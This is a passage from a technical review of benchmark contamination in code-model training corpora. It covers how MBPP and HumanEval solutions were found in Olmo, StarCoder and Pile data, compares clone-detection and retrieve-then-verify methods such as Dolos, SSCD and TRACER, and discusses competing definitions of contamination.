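Dates can rule out some explanations for a match. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge matched an MBPP task about reversing the vowels in a string with a Java program from Olmo's training data. A comment in the Java file dates it to 2018, three years before MBPP was published. The program also tests its function on the word "leetcode", which suggests that its author was working on a LeetCode exercise. If the date is right, the program cannot be a copy of the MBPP solution. It could be the source of the MBPP task, or both could come from an older exercise.

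A date after the benchmark's publication is only limited evidence of a leak, because people still write vowel-reversing functions independently. Dates can also mislead if someone copies an old file into a new project or leaves an old comment at the top of new code.

Copied tests are stronger evidence of a leak than a matching function, because the task largely determines what a correct solution must do, while a test's author can choose almost any input. For example, one test for the duplicates task uses the list `[1, 5, 7, 9]`. A corpus file that contains a suitable function and all of the benchmark's test inputs in the same order is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

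Shared errors can identify a source because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than to be right. One exercise in Olmo's data gives the sum of 2, 4, −3 and 5 as 11 instead of 8. Another exercise with the same numbers and the same wrong total would almost certainly have the same origin. Spiesberger and colleagues found mistakes in the reference solutions or tests of six MBPP tasks, and a corpus function that repeats one of these could indicate a leak. Common mistakes are less useful, since many C programmers must have written `4/3` in a formula for a sphere's volume without copying anyone.

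All this evidence is weaker in synthetic training data. A language model that has learned a benchmark solution can write it again with new names, comments and tests, and the result may look exactly like an independent solution. The model may also have drawn on many tutorials instead of the benchmark. The text alone will rarely be enough to identify the source, but the developer's records might be, if they show that the prompts used to generate the data included benchmark tasks.

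### Rival definitions of contamination

Researchers may disagree about whether a program is contamination even when they know exactly what it does and where it came from. For example, the exercise with the wrong total asks for the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list, known as the maximum-subarray problem. The judge matched it with an MBPP task that takes a string of 0s and 1s and asks for the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any unbroken part of it.

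The MBPP task becomes a maximum-subarray problem if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. The string `1001000` becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1. The reference solution keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, so the total goes 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. The answer is 4, from the substring `001000`, which has five 0s and one 1. The solution in the training data, Kadane's algorithm, keeps almost the same running total, but it doesn't include the step of turning the string into numbers, which is arguably the only original step in the MBPP task.

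The narrowest definition of contamination counts only copies of the benchmark's solution. Detectors such as Dolos can only approximate this definition, because they measure how similar code is, not where it came from. A broader definition counts any training item that poses the same task, whoever wrote it. Spiesberger and colleagues use an even broader definition, counting any item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark task. This includes more general problems that the same algorithm solves. The table applies each definition to some of the examples.

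| Training item | Copied solution? | Same task? | Enough to learn the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java translation of the duplicates check, with one mistake | yes | yes | yes |
| `is_simple`, if written independently | no | yes | yes |
| C sphere function | unknown | yes | yes |
| Dictionary sorted from smallest to largest | probably not | by its description | doubtful |
| Maximum-subarray exercise | no | no | disputed |
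| Check for an empty dictionary, compared with the word-length task | no | no | no |

The definition of contamination can greatly change the result of a search. Di and colleagues use three grades of contamination instead of yes or no. Two tasks are functionally identical if their solutions are interchangeable. They are nearly identical if one is a minor variant of the other, such as asking for the largest number in a list and its position instead of just the number. They have shared logic if their goals differ but the same core method solves both.

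The researchers labelled 540 pairs of benchmark and training tasks by hand and found 29 functionally identical, 108 nearly identical and 128 with shared logic. The share of contaminated pairs is 5% if only identical tasks count, 25% if nearly identical ones count too, and 49% if shared logic is enough. Two studies using different definitions could therefore examine the same data and report figures that differ by a factor of nine. These percentages are not contamination rates for any training set, because the researchers selected pairs with similar descriptions.

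The broad definitions sometimes disagree with each other too. In one example of shared logic, which Di and colleagues count as contamination, the benchmark task asks for the longest string in a list and gives a rule for breaking ties, while the training task has no such rule. The instructions that Spiesberger and colleagues gave their judge for MBPP would exclude this pair because the benchmark task asks for more than the training task does.

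The main argument for a broad definition is that a benchmark should measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, which it cannot do if the model has practised the same problem in other words. The objection is that the definition has no obvious limit. A textbook chapter on Kadane's algorithm would count as contamination of the MBPP task, although people are supposed to learn programming by studying general methods and then applying them.

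The fine-tuning experiments on MBPP do not settle the dispute, because they used rewritten versions of the MBPP tasks themselves. They did not test whether training on a maximum-subarray exercise raises the score on the task about 0s and 1s. Spiesberger and colleagues are most concerned about "shallow generalization", in which training on duplicates raises scores on the rest of a benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Training on rewritten MBPP solutions also raised the HumanEval score, so the gain does not fit this description.

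They also consider a more basic objection, that developers may reasonably want to include every common kind of task in the training data. A model trained this way could be very useful even if it does poorly on anything new. They accept this aim as valid but argue that developers who pursue it should say openly that their benchmarks no longer separate training and test material.

What counts as a leak depends on what the searcher wants to find out. A searcher who wants to know whether a developer trained on a benchmark's answers needs evidence of copying, so an independent solution from 2018 is irrelevant. That solution should count, however, when judging whether a score predicts performance on new problems, because the model could have learned from it just as well as from a copy. Reporting copies, independent solutions to the same task, and solutions to more general problems separately would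 let readers apply whichever definition they need.

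## Can a whole training corpus be searched for clones?

A developer can search a whole training corpus for clones, but closely comparing every benchmark solution with every piece of code in it would take too much computation. Large searches therefore use two stages, an approach called retrieve-then-verify. A fast method selects a small number of candidates, and a slower method then checks whether they are clones. The second method checks only those candidates, so the search misses any copy that the first method doesn't select.

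### The cost of comparing everything

Searching for clones within a collection of n functions means comparing n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A reduced version of BigCloneBench has 306,290 functions of at least ten lines, or about 47 billion pairs. A leak search needs fewer comparisons for a collection of the same size, because one member of every pair comes from the benchmark, but training corpora are far larger. Spiesberger and colleagues had 257 MBPP test tasks and about 350 million pieces of training text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Comparing every task with every piece of text would require 90 billion comparisons. Di and colleagues paid about one cent per pair to have GPT-5 judge code clones, and at that price, judging all 90 billion pairs would cost more than $850 million.

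Conventional detectors are also too slow. Riddell and colleagues estimate that searching just the Python files of The Stack for MBPP's solutions with a code-specific comparison would take 520,000 CPU hours, or about three weeks on a thousand processors. The estimate covers 500 solutions and about 60 GB of Python code, so searching other languages for translated solutions would take more time.

They avoided most of this computation with a two-stage search. For each solution, they used Levenshtein similarity to find the 500 most similar stretches of code, then ran Dolos only on those.

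### From files to candidates

*Using a Nearest-Neighbour, BERT-Based Approach for Scalable Clone Detection* (Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes SSCD, a tool that uses embeddings for the first stage. A parser splits each file into functions, and a CodeBERT model fine-tuned on clone pairs turns each function into an embedding of 768 numbers.

The tool stores the embeddings in an index that links each one to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one embedding and keeps moving to the linked embedding closest to the query, until none of the links lead to a closer one. The number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of functions, so a collection twice as large takes only slightly longer to search. But the method is approximate, because the search can stop before it reaches the closest function.

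SSCD returns the functions with the highest cosine similarity. In a leak search, a slower clone detector, the benchmark's tests or a language model would then check these functions.

The tool searched 320 million lines of Java in just under three hours. SourcererCC, the detector based on bags of tokens, had taken four and a half days on about 250 million lines. These times come from separate experiments, so their ratio is only approximate.

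A search for one benchmark may not need an index. If the benchmark has only a few hundred solutions, a program can compare each new embedding from the corpus with all of them and keep only the closest matches. Spiesberger and colleagues compared every benchmark item directly with every embedded piece of text. Embedding 260 GB of text took them about two days on eight Nvidia H100 AI chips.

Their budget did not cover the other 99% of the pretraining data. At the same speed, processing that data would take roughly 38,000 chip-hours, or about $76,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is a lot for an academic group but little for a company that trains leading models.

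Keeping the embeddings for later benchmarks would take about twice as much storage as the text itself. The 260 GB of text averages about 740 bytes per piece, and each embedding would take 1,536 bytes (768 numbers of two bytes each).

### Copies that the first stage misses

If the first stage finds 80% of the copies and the judge recognises 95% of those, the search finds 76% overall. A better judge could raise this to 80% at most.

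Length filters can remove some copies before any comparison. SSCD can skip functions below a minimum length, commonly six lines, and the median MBPP solution has five. Spiesberger and colleagues dropped pieces of text with fewer than 50 tokens, which would probably exclude a standalone copy of the duplicates check.

The ranking can also miss copies, because Riddell and colleagues used Dolos to compare structure only for the 500 candidates closest to each solution by text. The renamed copy, `is_simple`, made the list with a Levenshtein similarity of 79 out of 100. The researchers chose the limit of 500 partly because, for 95% of the solutions, the last candidate scored below 72 and no longer looked relevant. But a candidate whose text no longer resembles the solution may still share its structure, and they used Dolos to find such copies.

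Checking more candidates finds more duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked only the closest match in each training dataset, they found a semantic duplicate for 28% of Codeforces problems. Checking the closest 100 raised this to 76%, but each extra candidate adds to the work of judging.

Searching only a sample of the corpus also misses copies. A random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including any particular copy. If a solution has 99 copies, the median number that Matton and colleagues found on GitHub for HumanEval prompts, the sample has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99⁹⁹) of including at least one. A developer can use a sample to estimate how common duplicates are, but has to search the whole corpus to remove them.

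### Combining two embedding models

Two embedding models may miss different copies, so a searcher can merge their results. Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this on a company's private code in *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection*. They narrowed 76 language models to nine small ones that could produce code embeddings. They used three of these to compare 13 million lines of the company's C and C++ with 300 million lines of open-source code. An expert checked the 1,390 highest-ranked pairs from each search.

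The best single model, the 110-million-parameter version of CodeT5+, found 552 true clones with a precision of 39.7%. CodeBERT had a precision of 15.3%. Merging the two models' results raised precision to 46.9%, or about 100 more true clones than CodeT5+ alone. Even 46.9% is far below the scores above 0.9 that detectors often get on balanced test sets, and it covers only the highest-ranked pairs from a very large search.

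The results depend heavily on how the models' scores are merged. Suppose one model's scores run from 0.90 to 1.00 and another's from 0.20 to 0.80. Without an adjustment, the first model's worst candidate ranks above the second model's best. The researchers got their best result by rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, using (S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min), and adding them. Adding the scores without rescaling gave a precision of 19.5%.

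Adding the two models' scores also worked better than averaging them. If the models give a pair rescaled scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the average is 0.8, which ranks the pair below one that only one model found, with a score of 0.85. Adding the scores gives 1.6, so the pair that both models found ranks higher.

The 46.9% is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from 36 combinations of models and merging methods tried on the same code. On two much smaller collections, a pair of models beat its better member in only 30 of 72 cases, even with the best merging method for each pair. Using a second model also means embedding the whole corpus again.

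### When true matches are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if it examines a whole corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP task. One million items would then include 400 true matches. A detector with 95% recall would find 380 of them. If it also flagged 5% of the other 999,600 items, it would raise 49,980 false alarms, or about 130 for each true match. In general, if a share p of the items are true matches, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate, the number of false alarms per true match is

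F(1 − p) / (R · p).

To raise only one false alarm per true match, this detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,600.

A first stage can solve this problem by discarding most non-matches. The estimate of 4 in 10,000 comes from a two-stage search, in which about 40% of the closest 0.1% of items were duplicates. In a corpus of a million items, the detector would then judge only 1,000, made up of 400 true matches and 600 non-matches.

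The table also includes a cheaper judge, the open model Qwen3-30B, which Spiesberger and colleagues trained on pairs that a Gemini model had labelled. It recognised 89.3% of the duplicates in a validation set and wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 non-duplicates (0.7%).

| Judge and items examined, per million | True matches found | False alarms | False alarms per true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 5% false positives, all items | 380 | 49,980 | 132 |
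| 95% recall, 5% false positives, closest 1,000 | 380 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Trained Qwen3-30B, all items | 357 | 7,140 | 20 |
| Trained Qwen3-30B, closest 1,000 | 357 | 4 | 0.01 |

The Qwen model's precision was 97.7% on the validation set, where a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. On the whole million items, it would be about 5%. This estimate is based on only three false positives, so the model's real false-positive rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

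The calculation assumes that the judge makes false matches as often among close candidates as among random items, although close candidates are harder to reject. The Gemini judge seems to roughly match the assumed figures on close candidates. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, it labelled at least 96% of equivalent or identical tasks as duplicates and at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. It did worse when the benchmark task was only a special case or component of the training item, missing 16.5% of such MBPP pairs.

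The rate of 4 in 10,000 is also high, because MBPP tasks are common exercises and the definition of a duplicate is broad. Actual copies are probably much rarer. If a task had only 100 matches among 350 million items, all in the closest 0.1%, the judge would have to examine 350,000 items and raise about 184 false alarms per true match. To find copies that rare, the first stage has to rank them much nearer the top.

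### TRACER step by step

TRACER, the detector that Di and colleagues presented in 2026, uses four stages to compare the tasks in a benchmark with those in a fine-tuning dataset.

First, a language model rewrites every task description in a short, standard form. For example, one HumanEval task is to check whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing one, and a training task with a much longer description is to check for a "valid parentheses sequence". The model reduces each description to a single sentence. Two researchers checked 480 rewritten descriptions and found that 95% to 100% had kept their meaning, depending on the model.

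Second, TRACER embeds the descriptions and computes the similarity of each pair. It labels pairs at 0.9 or above as functionally identical and pairs at 0.6 or below as unrelated. Third, a language model labels each pair in between as functionally identical, nearly identical, shared logic or unrelated.

Fourth, a language model removes pairs in which either task is trivial, that is, a single basic operation usually available as a built-in function. This filter can conflict with the labels. Di and colleagues illustrate "functionally identical" with two tasks that ask for the largest number in a list, but the filter's instructions give `max(array)` as an example of a trivial function.

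To test TRACER, the researchers paired tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench with tasks from three fine-tuning datasets. They kept the 171,654 pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.5 and drew an equal number at random from each of the nine combinations of benchmark and dataset. They labelled the sampled pairs by hand, using 225 to set the thresholds and 540 for the test. The average F1 across the four labels was 0.91 with GPT-5 as the language model and 0.72 with the small open model Qwen3-14B. The next table shows the effect of removing each stage from the GPT-5 version.

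| Stage removed | F1 across four labels |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Rewriting the descriptions | 0.72 |
| Embedding filter | 0.89 |
| Language model judge, with similarity thresholds instead | 0.37 |
| Trivial-task filter | 0.74 |

The embedding filter hardly affects accuracy, but it reduces the number of pairs for the judge from 171,654 to 13,489 and the cost from $1,636 to $129. The $1,636 covers only the pairs left after the researchers discarded those with a similarity of 0.5 or below. Comparing HumanEval with just CodeAlpaca, the smallest of the three datasets, produces about 3.3 million pairs, which would cost about $31,000 to judge.

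The figures also seem to leave out the cost of rewriting. They work out at about 950 tokens per judged pair both with and without the filter. Rewriting would add the same number of tokens in each case, so including it would make the average higher with the filter, when fewer pairs are judged. Rewriting could be the most expensive stage for a large corpus, since every training item needs it. If rewriting one item costs as much as judging one pair, 350 million items would cost about $3.3 million.

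When the three kinds of contamination count as one, TRACER has an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for a baseline adapted from Riddell and colleagues' program comparison and 0.57 for a search based on shared words. A language model judge that Yang, Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2023 scores 0.29. It made no false matches but found only 17% of the contaminated pairs, perhaps because it checks for rephrased versions of the same task, while more than 80% of these pairs are near variants or share only their logic.

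Flagging every pair in this test would give an F1 of 0.66, slightly above the program-similarity baseline. The baseline is still better than chance, since its precision and recall imply that it classified about 70% of pairs correctly. But the test measures whether two tasks are related, while a program comparison can only find solutions that look alike.

TRACER's recall of 0.91 may not apply to a full search. If about half of the 171,654 pairs were contaminated, as in the test, there would be about 84,000 contaminated pairs, far more than the 13,489 that reached the judge. Pairs that scored 0.9 or above skipped the judge, but they are unlikely to account for the difference, since only 5% of the test pairs are functionally identical. The test set may contain too many pairs from combinations with a high share of matches. If not, the embedding filter must be discarding most contaminated pairs.

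### Task descriptions or code?

Di and colleagues argue for comparing descriptions because a benchmark task is defined mainly by its description, and one task can have many correct solutions that share little code. Two descriptions of the duplicates check would probably be similar, even if one came with the set comparison and the other with the sorting version. Fine-tuning datasets suit this method because nearly every item has an instruction.

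Pretraining data often consists of code with no description for TRACER to rewrite, as with the function `is_simple` and the C function for the volume of a sphere. Di and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss evidence in the programs themselves. A searcher could first have a language model describe each function, which would take about as much compute as rewriting, but a short description may omit the detail that identifies the task.

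To search pretraining data, Spiesberger and colleagues embedded the MBPP descriptions and solutions separately, so that code without a description could still match a solution. For fine-tuning data, they joined each description to its solution, to match the format of an instruction followed by an answer.

Another advantage of searching for descriptions is that fast tools for searching ordinary text already exist. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a search of 1.4 trillion tokens that usually takes less than 0.3 seconds and allows for changed, added or missing words. The tool lists words similar to the first word of the query and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each one with words similar to the next query word and drops every phrase that does not occur in the corpus. A search for "numbers are different" could find "numbers are distinct" this way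 without checking every possible combination of synonyms.

The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, and the search still follows the word order of the query. It could find a lightly reworded task description but is poorly suited to code. Variables can be renamed to words that aren't synonyms, such as `data` to `graph`, and translating code into Java changes both the words and their order.

Some developers use semantic search only on the smaller fine-tuning dataset. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents small language models for robots, reports using embeddings to compare fine-tuning instructions with benchmark questions. The developers searched the pretraining corpus for five-word runs from the questions, giving more weight to rare runs, and then compared the documents they found with both the questions and the answers. This search would miss a file that contains only a translated solution, because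 the file shares no such runs with the question.

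## What have searches of real training corpora found?

Researchers have found benchmark solutions, or close equivalents, in every large open code corpus they have searched for them. The rates they report vary widely. For MBPP, they range from 0.4% of the tasks in one corpus to all of them in another, mostly because the searches counted different things as a match. No published search appears to have used a detector built to match code across programming languages, so nobody knows how many translated solutions training data contains.

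### HumanEval in seven datasets

In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues searched seven coding datasets for HumanEval tasks. They used an embedding model to find the training items most similar to each task, then used GPT-4 to check whether those items were rephrased versions of it.

| Dataset | Items searched | HumanEval tasks found (of 164) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack, 4 GB sample | 500,000 | 31 | 18.9% |
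| StarCoderData, 2.4 GB sample | 500,000 | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeExercise-Python | 27,000 | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | 21 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama, 16 GB sample of GitHub code | 1,625,000 | 14 | 8.5% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,300 | 13 | 7.9% |
| Rosetta Code | 4,260 | 4 | 2.4% |

The Stack has more than 6 TB of code, so the sample covers less than a thousandth of it, and the whole collection probably contains versions of many more tasks.

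The matches include both copies and common exercises. One file in The Stack repeats a HumanEval description and its solution almost word for word. A match in StarCoderData is a debugging exercise built on the HumanEval task of checking whether a number is a cube. It keeps the description but changes the power operator `**` to `^`, which is bitwise XOR in Python. Since `4 ^ 3` is 7, the program wrongly reports that 64 is not a cube. A search that kept only code that passes the benchmark's tests would discard this exercise, although it contains nearly the whole solution.

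The RedPajama example looks more like independent work. Like the HumanEval solution, it converts a number to another base, but it uses recursion instead of a loop and supports bases up to 16. It also returns "0" for zero, where the HumanEval solution returns an empty string. The CodeAlpaca example adds up the numbers from 1 to n, a common beginner exercise.

In a separate test with 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs per language, GPT-4 recognised HumanEval solutions translated into C with an F1 of 0.97 and into JavaScript with an F1 of 0.98. CodeLlama embeddings with a fixed threshold scored only 0.44 and 0.50, no better than guessing. In the CodeAlpaca search, GPT-4 judged only the closest item to each task. If the researchers did the same with the larger datasets, one similar Python exercise would be enough to keep a C or Java translation from reaching GPT-4.

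### Solutions with a perfect match

In 2024, Riddell and colleagues searched for reference solutions instead of tasks in the Python files of StarCoderData (60 GB) and the GitHub part (about 100 GB) of the Pile, an older open collection of text and code. Each solution's score is the higher of its Levenshtein and Dolos similarities to the closest program found. The table gives the percentage of solutions that reached each score.

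| Benchmark and corpus | Score of 100 | Above 90 | Above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP in StarCoderData | 20.8 | 32.2 | 50.8 |
| MBPP in the Pile | 3.6 | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| HumanEval in StarCoderData | 18.9 | 39.6 | 63.4 |
| HumanEval in the Pile | 12.2 | 15.9 | 29.9 |

Riddell and colleagues count a solution as seen only if it scores 100, but a short solution can get a perfect Dolos score by chance. For example, one MBPP task is to find the closest number smaller than n, and its solution is `return (N - 1)`. Dolos ignores names, so it would match this solution to a function that subtracts 1 from the width of a window. The researchers found at least ten programs similar to this solution, and they acknowledge that some of their perfect matches are false.

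Models did much better on the tasks with a match. StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on StarCoderData, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP tasks whose solutions appeared in that data and 33.8% of the rest. But the tasks with a match may be easier, since programmers write simple functions more often than difficult ones.

To test this, Riddell and colleagues used CodeGen-NL, a model of similar size trained on the Pile, where only two of the 104 solutions had a perfect match. It solved 11.5% of these tasks and 21.7% of the rest. The tasks with solutions in StarCoderBase's training data were therefore harder than the others for a model trained on almost none of those solutions, which is good evidence against the objection. It does not prove that the copies caused the higher score, because a corpus that contains a solution probably also contains a lot of similar code, and the researchers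 could not afford to retrain a model without the copies.

The same comparison fails for HumanEval because the two corpora contain many of the same solutions. Of the 31 tasks with a match in StarCoderData, 16 also have one in the Pile. CodeGen-NL did better on the 31 tasks too, solving 48.4% of them compared with 6.8% of the rest.

The published percentages allow a rough check on whether HumanEval tasks with a match are easier than the others. CodeGen-NL solved 24 HumanEval tasks, including 15 of the 31 with a match in StarCoderData and 12 of the 20 with a match in the Pile. At most 12 of the 15 solved tasks with a StarCoderData match can also have a match in the Pile. The model therefore solved at least three of the 15 tasks with a match only in StarCoderData (20%), and at most nine of the 129 with no match in either corpus (7%). The numbers are very small, but they suggest that tasks with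 a match are easier, and that part of the difference in scores is not due to leaks.

Riddell and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss similar programs in Java, because they searched only the Python files in StarCoderData. Searching the Java files too would not have helped much. A Java translation would still have needed to be among the 500 stretches of code closest in spelling to the Python solution, and even then Dolos could not have compared Java with Python.

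### 83 benchmarks in StarCoder's training data

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, checked 83 software-engineering benchmarks against the Python, Java and C/C++ files in StarCoder's training data. They used MinHash to compare 1.7 trillion pairs and flagged 6,691 with an estimated Jaccard index of at least 0.7. Two experienced programmers independently judged each flagged pair, and a third settled disagreements. The programmers confirmed 1,950 pairs, or 29%, as duplicates.

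On average, 4.8% of the items in a Python benchmark had leaked, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. A few benchmarks account for most of this leakage. All 40 programs in QuixBugs, a set of faulty programs to repair, had leaked because the corpus included a copy of the benchmark's repository. Without QuixBugs, the Python average would be about 2%. The published table lists a rate of 10.8% for APPS, a large set of contest problems, but 108 leaked items out of 10,000 is 1.1%.

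Three of these searches looked for HumanEval in StarCoder's training data, with very different results.

| Search | How it found matches | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Chiang and colleagues | embeddings, then GPT-4 | 15.9% | – |
| Riddell and colleagues | text similarity, then Dolos | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MinHash, then human judges | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Zhou and colleagues found only three HumanEval tasks and four MBPP tasks. These low rates are mainly a result of the search method, MinHash, which compares whole files and so misses a copy that shares its file with several other functions. The human judges probably didn't lower the rates, because they accepted all seven pairs that MinHash found.

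The search also included published translations of both benchmarks. It found no copies of HumanEval's Java and C++ versions in two separate collections, or of MBPP's in one. The translations date from 2022 or later, and StarCoder's code was collected between 2015 and 2022, so few copies could have existed before collection ended. The result also doesn't show whether the code contains solutions that other people translated themselves.

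Clone-detection benchmarks can leak too. Of the 912 BigCloneBench items that Zhou and colleagues checked, 508 (55.7%) were in StarCoder's training data, and 504 of these came from a single repository, `cragkhit/elasticsearch`. They suspect that this repository was also in the collection of Java code used to build BigCloneBench, but could not check because the download link had expired. A model trained on this code may not have seen which pairs are labelled as clones, but its BigCloneBench score may still overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar programs.

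Zhou and colleagues also compared scores on leaked and non-leaked tasks. StarCoder's 7-billion-parameter version solved 4.4% of the leaked APPS test problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the rest. The difference rests on very few tasks. The published percentages are consistent with 45 leaked problems, six of which the model solved once in three attempts. The researchers did not check whether the leaked problems were easier.

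One attempt to identify leaked items without access to the corpus ranked 1,300 items, half of them leaked, by how well StarCoder predicted their text. Typically only 40% to 50% of the top-ranked items had leaked, which is no better than choosing at random.

### Every MBPP task in Olmo's data

In 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data. For each benchmark task, a Gemini model judged whether the 100 closest items in each of five datasets were semantic duplicates. They found duplicates of all 257 MBPP test tasks and of 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems. When the model judged only the closest item, they still found a duplicate for about 90% of the MBPP tasks. All five datasets contained MBPP duplicates.

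Olmo's developers had already removed items that shared 13-word runs with benchmarks, but some exact copies remained. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles word for word in Olmo's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected this.

The researchers had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by how the two items were related. The table gives percentages.

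| Relation of the training item to the benchmark task | MBPP (1,200 pairs) | Codeforces (1,150 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same words | 2.2 | 15.3 |
| Same task reworded, same programming language | 19.3 | 9.9 |
| Same task and solution in another programming language | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| Same task in another human language | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Opposite question, same logic | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| More general task | 22.6 | 8.0 |
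| Different task, same algorithm | 42.9 | 63.2 |

Only the top four rows, about 30% of the MBPP pairs and 27% of the Codeforces pairs, are versions of the same task. In some other pairs, the training task is more general. For example, one training task is to list the elements two lists have in common, while the MBPP task is only to check whether there are any. Someone who can do the first can easily do the second, but neither task was copied from the other.

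Spiesberger and colleagues do not report how many tasks have a duplicate when only the top four rows are counted. MBPP's 100% might not fall much by that count, because its tasks are common exercises. The Codeforces figure could fall a lot, since nearly two-thirds of its duplicates share only an algorithm with the benchmark problem.

The Codeforces figure also counts matching problems whether or not their solutions work. In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. Alice must always choose a tastier cake than any she has eaten before, and Bob tries to keep her total as low as possible. One item in Olmo's fine-tuning data restates this problem so closely that the judge labelled it "exact", but its program never counts Alice's first cake. For five cakes with tastiness 1 to 5, it returns 2 instead of 3. A published match for another problem, about cutting triangles from a polygonal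 cake, also comes with a faulty program. A model that memorised these programs would fail the benchmark's tests, though it might still benefit from training on the problems.

The estimate that 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate any given MBPP task needs more caution. Across all 350 million pieces of text in the search, that rate implies about 140,000 duplicates per task, but elsewhere the same paper puts the number at "tens to one hundred" across the entire dataset. The lower figure may include only duplicates among the items given to the judge.

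The higher figure may also be too high for most of the corpus. It is based on the closest 0.1% of items, and the researchers drew the same number of those items from each of the five datasets. Three of the five are small fine-tuning sets full of programming exercises, while nearly all the text is in the pretraining sample. If duplicates are rarer in ordinary web pages and code files, the rate for the whole corpus would be well below 4 in 10,000.

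### Clone methods on the known duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how many of the confirmed MBPP duplicates other methods would have removed.

| Method | MBPP duplicate pairs removed |
|---|---|
| MinHash (0.8) with 13-word matching | 0.00% |
| 13-word matching alone | 0.10% |
| UniXcoder embeddings, cosine of at least 0.8 | 0.20% |
| Code-clone detection | 0.21% |
| 50-character matching | 0.27% |
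| All the tested methods together | 0.57% |

The clone detector removed about one duplicate in 500 and did slightly worse than simple string matching, but we can infer little from this result about what better detectors could do. The detector combined MinHash, a check for Type-2 clones, and CodeBLEU, which scores two programs by their shared words, syntax and data flow. All three compare the form of the code, and none was designed to find a solution that uses another method or another language.

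UniXcoder, a 2022 code embedding model, can compare programs in different languages, but the fixed similarity threshold of 0.8 may have been far too high. The best threshold for the same model can vary widely between test sets.

A larger problem is that most of the duplicates are not clones, which is why Di and colleagues compared task descriptions. For example, a clone detector would not be expected to match a function that lists common elements with one that returns `True` or `False`.

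This explains only part of the poor result. About 21.5% of the classified MBPP pairs are the same task in the same programming language, either almost word for word or reworded. Even if all the pairs that the clone detector removed were in this group, it would have found only about one in a hundred of the group. A programmer can solve a reworded task with completely different code. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, takes items from the end and reverses the result. The solution in the training data instead calls itself on each inner list. The two solutions are Type-4 clones, which tools that compare the form of code usually miss.

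The test also favours the embedding model that Spiesberger and colleagues used to find the duplicates, a general-purpose text model with eight billion parameters. Any pair that this model ranked too low never reached the judge, so it was not in the test. Clone detection might have found some of those pairs, such as a renamed copy in the middle of a long file, which an embedding of the surrounding text might hide. The table also reports only how many true duplicates each method removed, not how many harmless items the same settings would remove from the corpus.

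### How many duplicates are translations?

The 7.9% of MBPP pairs in another programming language amounts to about 95 pairs, and the 0.3% of Codeforces pairs to about three. One of the published MBPP matches is the Java program from 2018 that reverses the vowels in a string. The reference solution first collects all the vowels in a string called `vowels`. It then goes through the text again and replaces each vowel with the last one left in the collection:

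```python
    for char in str1:
        if char in "aeiouAEIOU":
            result_string += vowels[-1]
            vowels = vowels[:-1]
        else:
            result_string += char
```

The Java program goes through the text only once, working inwards from both ends. It moves each of its two positions past any consonants. When both are at vowels, it swaps the letters and moves both positions one step further in.

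Both programs turn "leetcode" into "leotcede". Ignoring spaces, symbols and capitals, the longest string they share is the 16-character `reversevowelsstr`, which comes from the function's name and the start of its parameter list. A check that requires a 50-character match would miss this pair. A detector that converts both programs to a common syntax tree would also miss it, because one program builds new strings in two loops and the other swaps letters in a single loop. Running the benchmark's tests on the Java function would find the match, and a good cross-language embedding model might too.

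The 7.9% covers any program in another language that solves the same task in a way the classifier labeled as the same, whether or not it is a leaked translation of the reference solution. The Java program in this example is older than MBPP, so it cannot be a translation of the MBPP solution. Some of the 95 pairs may be true translations, but Spiesberger and colleagues did not try to trace their origins.

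However, 7.9% probably underestimates how many equivalent programs exist in other languages. The classifier had to choose one relation for each pair, so it could have counted a Java program for a more general task under "more general task" instead. The judge was instructed to ignore code, so it may have rejected programs without a task description, although it accepted the Java program and the C function for the volume of a sphere, which have none. An embedding model may also rank Python programs above equivalent ones in Java, which would leave fewer Java programs for the judge.

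The 0.3% figure for Codeforces is even less informative, because the judge there had to mark a training item "unrelated" if it contained only code and no problem description. Programmers often publish their contest solutions on GitHub without the problem text, so this rule excluded many of the files most likely to contain a solution in C++ or Java. The rule makes sense for comparing problems, but it means the figure is not evidence that translated solutions are rare. The "translated solution" category also fits Codeforces badly, because contestants may use many languages and there is no single original to translate from.

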